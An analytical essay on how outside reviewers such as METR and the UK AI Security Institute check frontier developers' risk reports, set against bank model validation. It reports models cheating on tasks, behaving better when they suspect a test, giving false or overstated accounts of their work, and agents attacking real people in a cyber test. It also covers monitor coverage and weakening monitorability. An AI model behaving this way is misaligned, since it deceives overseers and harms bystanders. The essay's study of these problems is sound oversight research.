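METR (2026) was blunter in May about Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*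 (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could only publish its opinion, not send the model back to its developers as a bank validator could.

### More access for METR, more redactions for the public

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had arranged one of its autumn reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, before this change. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". METR used the deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

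| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, written answers, one checklist interview | Publication review, no changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report, internal critique, written answers | Redaction and veto, one minor issue reworded |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and veto, no redactions |
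| Research speed, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction, most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, which is much better than silent editing. But because the public can't see that evidence, it now has to trust METR, much as METR previously had to trust Anthropic.

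Outside reviewers can point out where a developer's public risk report is less precise than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

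METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer who repeatedly accepts that the risk is low can look like a rubber stamp, and this disagreement is some evidence that METR is not one. But METR published its verdict on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, and an early warning loses much of its value in that time.

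### Who chooses the reviewer and who decides on release

Neither the 2025 review nor the March 2026 one mentions a fee from Anthropic, and METR raises money from donors. But Anthropic chose METR and controls what it sees. A nonprofit whose work depends on access has a reason to keep the company happy, and trials that varied who pays the auditor show how badly reviewers can perform when the reviewed party chooses them. METR's harsh review in May suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. The veto over publication was a more obvious weakness, and METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

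METR's competence is easier to defend. Its staff build their own tests, and their objections to the survey were specific and correct. They still had to accept some claims from Anthropic that they could not check, such as its estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. METR mostly influences what Anthropic writes, and none of these reviews gave it the power to delay a release.

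METR worked differently with OpenAI in 2025, testing GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI software that read the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The software also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered an assurance checklist, which made METR more confident in its measurements. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, said the redactions included details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, and that none had affected the conclusions. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, about a week before the launch. This gave METR time to warn the company, but a serious problem would have been hard to investigate in a week, and METR could not have made OpenAI delay the launch.

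In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the industry report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement but cautions that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reviewer who examines several developers can ask why one has a safeguard that another lacks, which isn't possible when reviewing only one.

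### The UK institute as a reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It runs its own tests on models, often before release, so it depends less than METR on a developer's written argument. For example, AISI tested whether early versions of two Claude models were inclined to sabotage safety research, in simulations of how an AI company might use them.

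The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has good incentives in one respect, since taxpayers fund it and it has no stake in a launch. But it needs developers' cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. OpenAI's Astra model went through the institute's tests the same week.

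Anthropic may have had a good reason, since only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first and the US government had restricted exports of an earlier generation that summer. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the gap was short. Even so, a bank supervisor's access to the next model does not depend on the bank's willingness to show it.

In August the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who were not involved in the test. It had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. In response, it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident casts doubt on the institute's competence at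 the time, though its decision to publish the details suggests that its incentives are good.

### No record of catastrophes to back-test

There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with a developer's risk estimate, whereas a bank can compare its loan forecasts with actual defaults because some borrowers default every year.

A quiet period after release is a poor substitute for outside review. If one model has a 10% chance a year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance, their chances of going a month without one are 99.1% and 99.99%, so a quiet month hardly helps to tell them apart. It helps even less with sabotage that does its damage years later. METR had better grounds for treating the quiet weeks as evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do, because many people were trying the model on hard tasks and would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability.

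Banks face a milder version of this problem with long-term loans, and they use early-warning measures while they wait. The equivalent for AI is a record of smaller incidents. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic do more to collect and document them, and in March 2026 that it monitor close to 100% of internal use of its coding agent instead of 10%. If a model did something seriously wrong five times in a year, a perfect monitor covering a random 10% of its work would have a 41% chance of detecting at least one instance.

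Someone also has to check that the monitors work. METR had suggested testing them on known incidents or on models deliberately given flaws. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring, though METR's advice may not have prompted it.

### When a model suspects a test

An advanced AI model, unlike a loan formula, may give different answers when a validator is watching. When the UK institute tested the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

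If a tester runs a model 1,000 times, sees no bad behaviour, and the runs are a fair sample of real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the model behaves badly less than 0.3% of the time. If only the 40 runs in which the model did not mention a test are a fair sample, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. More runs would lower that limit slowly, since only one in 25 would count towards the sample.

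This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. It may also be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The effect on the results depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this. Investigators examine readings from inside the model, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met both conditions for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, including in which direction. Eight months earlier, in March, METR had recommended investigating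 these effects. Anthropic evidently took the subject seriously, but METR's recommendation had not yet led it to produce the estimate that a reviewer most needs.

A reviewer can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same test with and without a clear sign that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs normally and 7% when a line in the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that the newer model recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five, though the same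 test would have been nearly accurate for its predecessor. A reviewer would therefore have to repeat this check for every new model.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes bad results harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined Mythos 5, the model involved in the institute's incident. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that is careless about whether its victims are real is dangerous for that reason alone. Good behaviour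 from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves much less weight.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Two competent reviewers can therefore see the same improvement and not know whether it is real. The problem may get worse. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December the institute's own tests indicated a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems easier to monitor.

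### Reviewers who know less than the system

A bank's validator can usually learn to understand a loan formula, but the people who review a frontier model may have less expertise than the model in the work it is doing, and they increasingly need AI to read it all. If the reviewing AI tends to miss the same flaws as the model, it adds less protection than it seems to. For example, an AI system might miss 10% of the flaws in a safety argument it has written, and a second system might also miss 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both. If the second system misses half of the flaws the first one missed, 5% get past both.

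Anthropic's August 2026 report includes Claude's review of the report's own risk assessment. This may well catch mistakes, but Claude is an Anthropic product reviewing an assessment of Anthropic's models. METR had recommended using several different AI models for important reviews, with people checking their judgments. Even then, the models in *TASTE* struggled to match experts' choices between safety proposals.

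In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but whose results were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both results. Their verdicts are unusually trustworthy because they had worked on the same questions themselves. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that agents can write working code and still produce research that an expert will not accept.

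In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI detected this because it could measure the gain without relying on the write-ups. Someone who reviewed only the write-ups might have approved them.

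peralice nearly made that mistake. When software flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's own account of its work made the flags look like errors in the software. A closer look at the code showed that the account was false.

A developer's safety case rarely allows either kind of check, because no outside expert has already solved the same problem and no score measures whether a model would sabotage its successors. The closest available substitute is to train known flaws into a model and see whether the developer's tests find them, though this has the weakness that METR pointed out in 2025.

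Mathematics is at the other extreme. A proof-checking program verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, so a reviewer does not have to follow an argument that may be beyond her. She still has to check that the program verified the right statement. Suppose somebody asks an AI system whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and the program will correctly accept a one-line disproof of a statement nobody asked about. Instead of reading perhaps hundreds of pages, the reviewer compares one sentence with its formal translation and checks the definitions the translation uses.

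Formal proof helps with AI safety only where somebody can state the desired property precisely. For example, a program could prove that a piece of software never sends data to an outside address. But nobody has an agreed formal definition of a model that will not contribute to a catastrophe, so a reviewer given a proof of some narrower property would still have to judge how much that property matters.

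### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to this, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require resident evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers. The legislation would also let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

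METR's early reviews show why resident evaluators would help. A team that managed only one checklist interview in 2025 could talk to dozens of people if it worked at the company's offices, and could object before the company started using a model. It could also observe how staff handle problems, which a written report may leave out.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that the September commitment does not make METR a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

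The objection about authority is the most serious, because more staff and stricter conflict rules would not solve it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but they can still lose their access. Bank supervisors have legal powers that do not depend on the bank's goodwill, but even those do not guarantee a challenge. The OCC, for example, asked no questions when it received JPMorgan's emails about the new risk model.

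Resident evaluators may also grow lenient over the years, as Tirole warned about supervisors. A public body could choose them and move them between companies, though each new team would need time to learn how a company works.

Amodei's November plan would partly answer the complaint about authority, because it would give the government the power to block training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". His concern has some basis, since large developers can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones, but it is about who should bear the cost rather than whether the evaluators would find anything.

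The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would usually give an outside reviewer time to reach a verdict before a company used the model to build its successor. METR took 69 days from receiving the draft to finishing its review of the 2025 pilot, and 21 days for Opus 4.6. The wait would only help if somebody could extend it when the verdict was bad.
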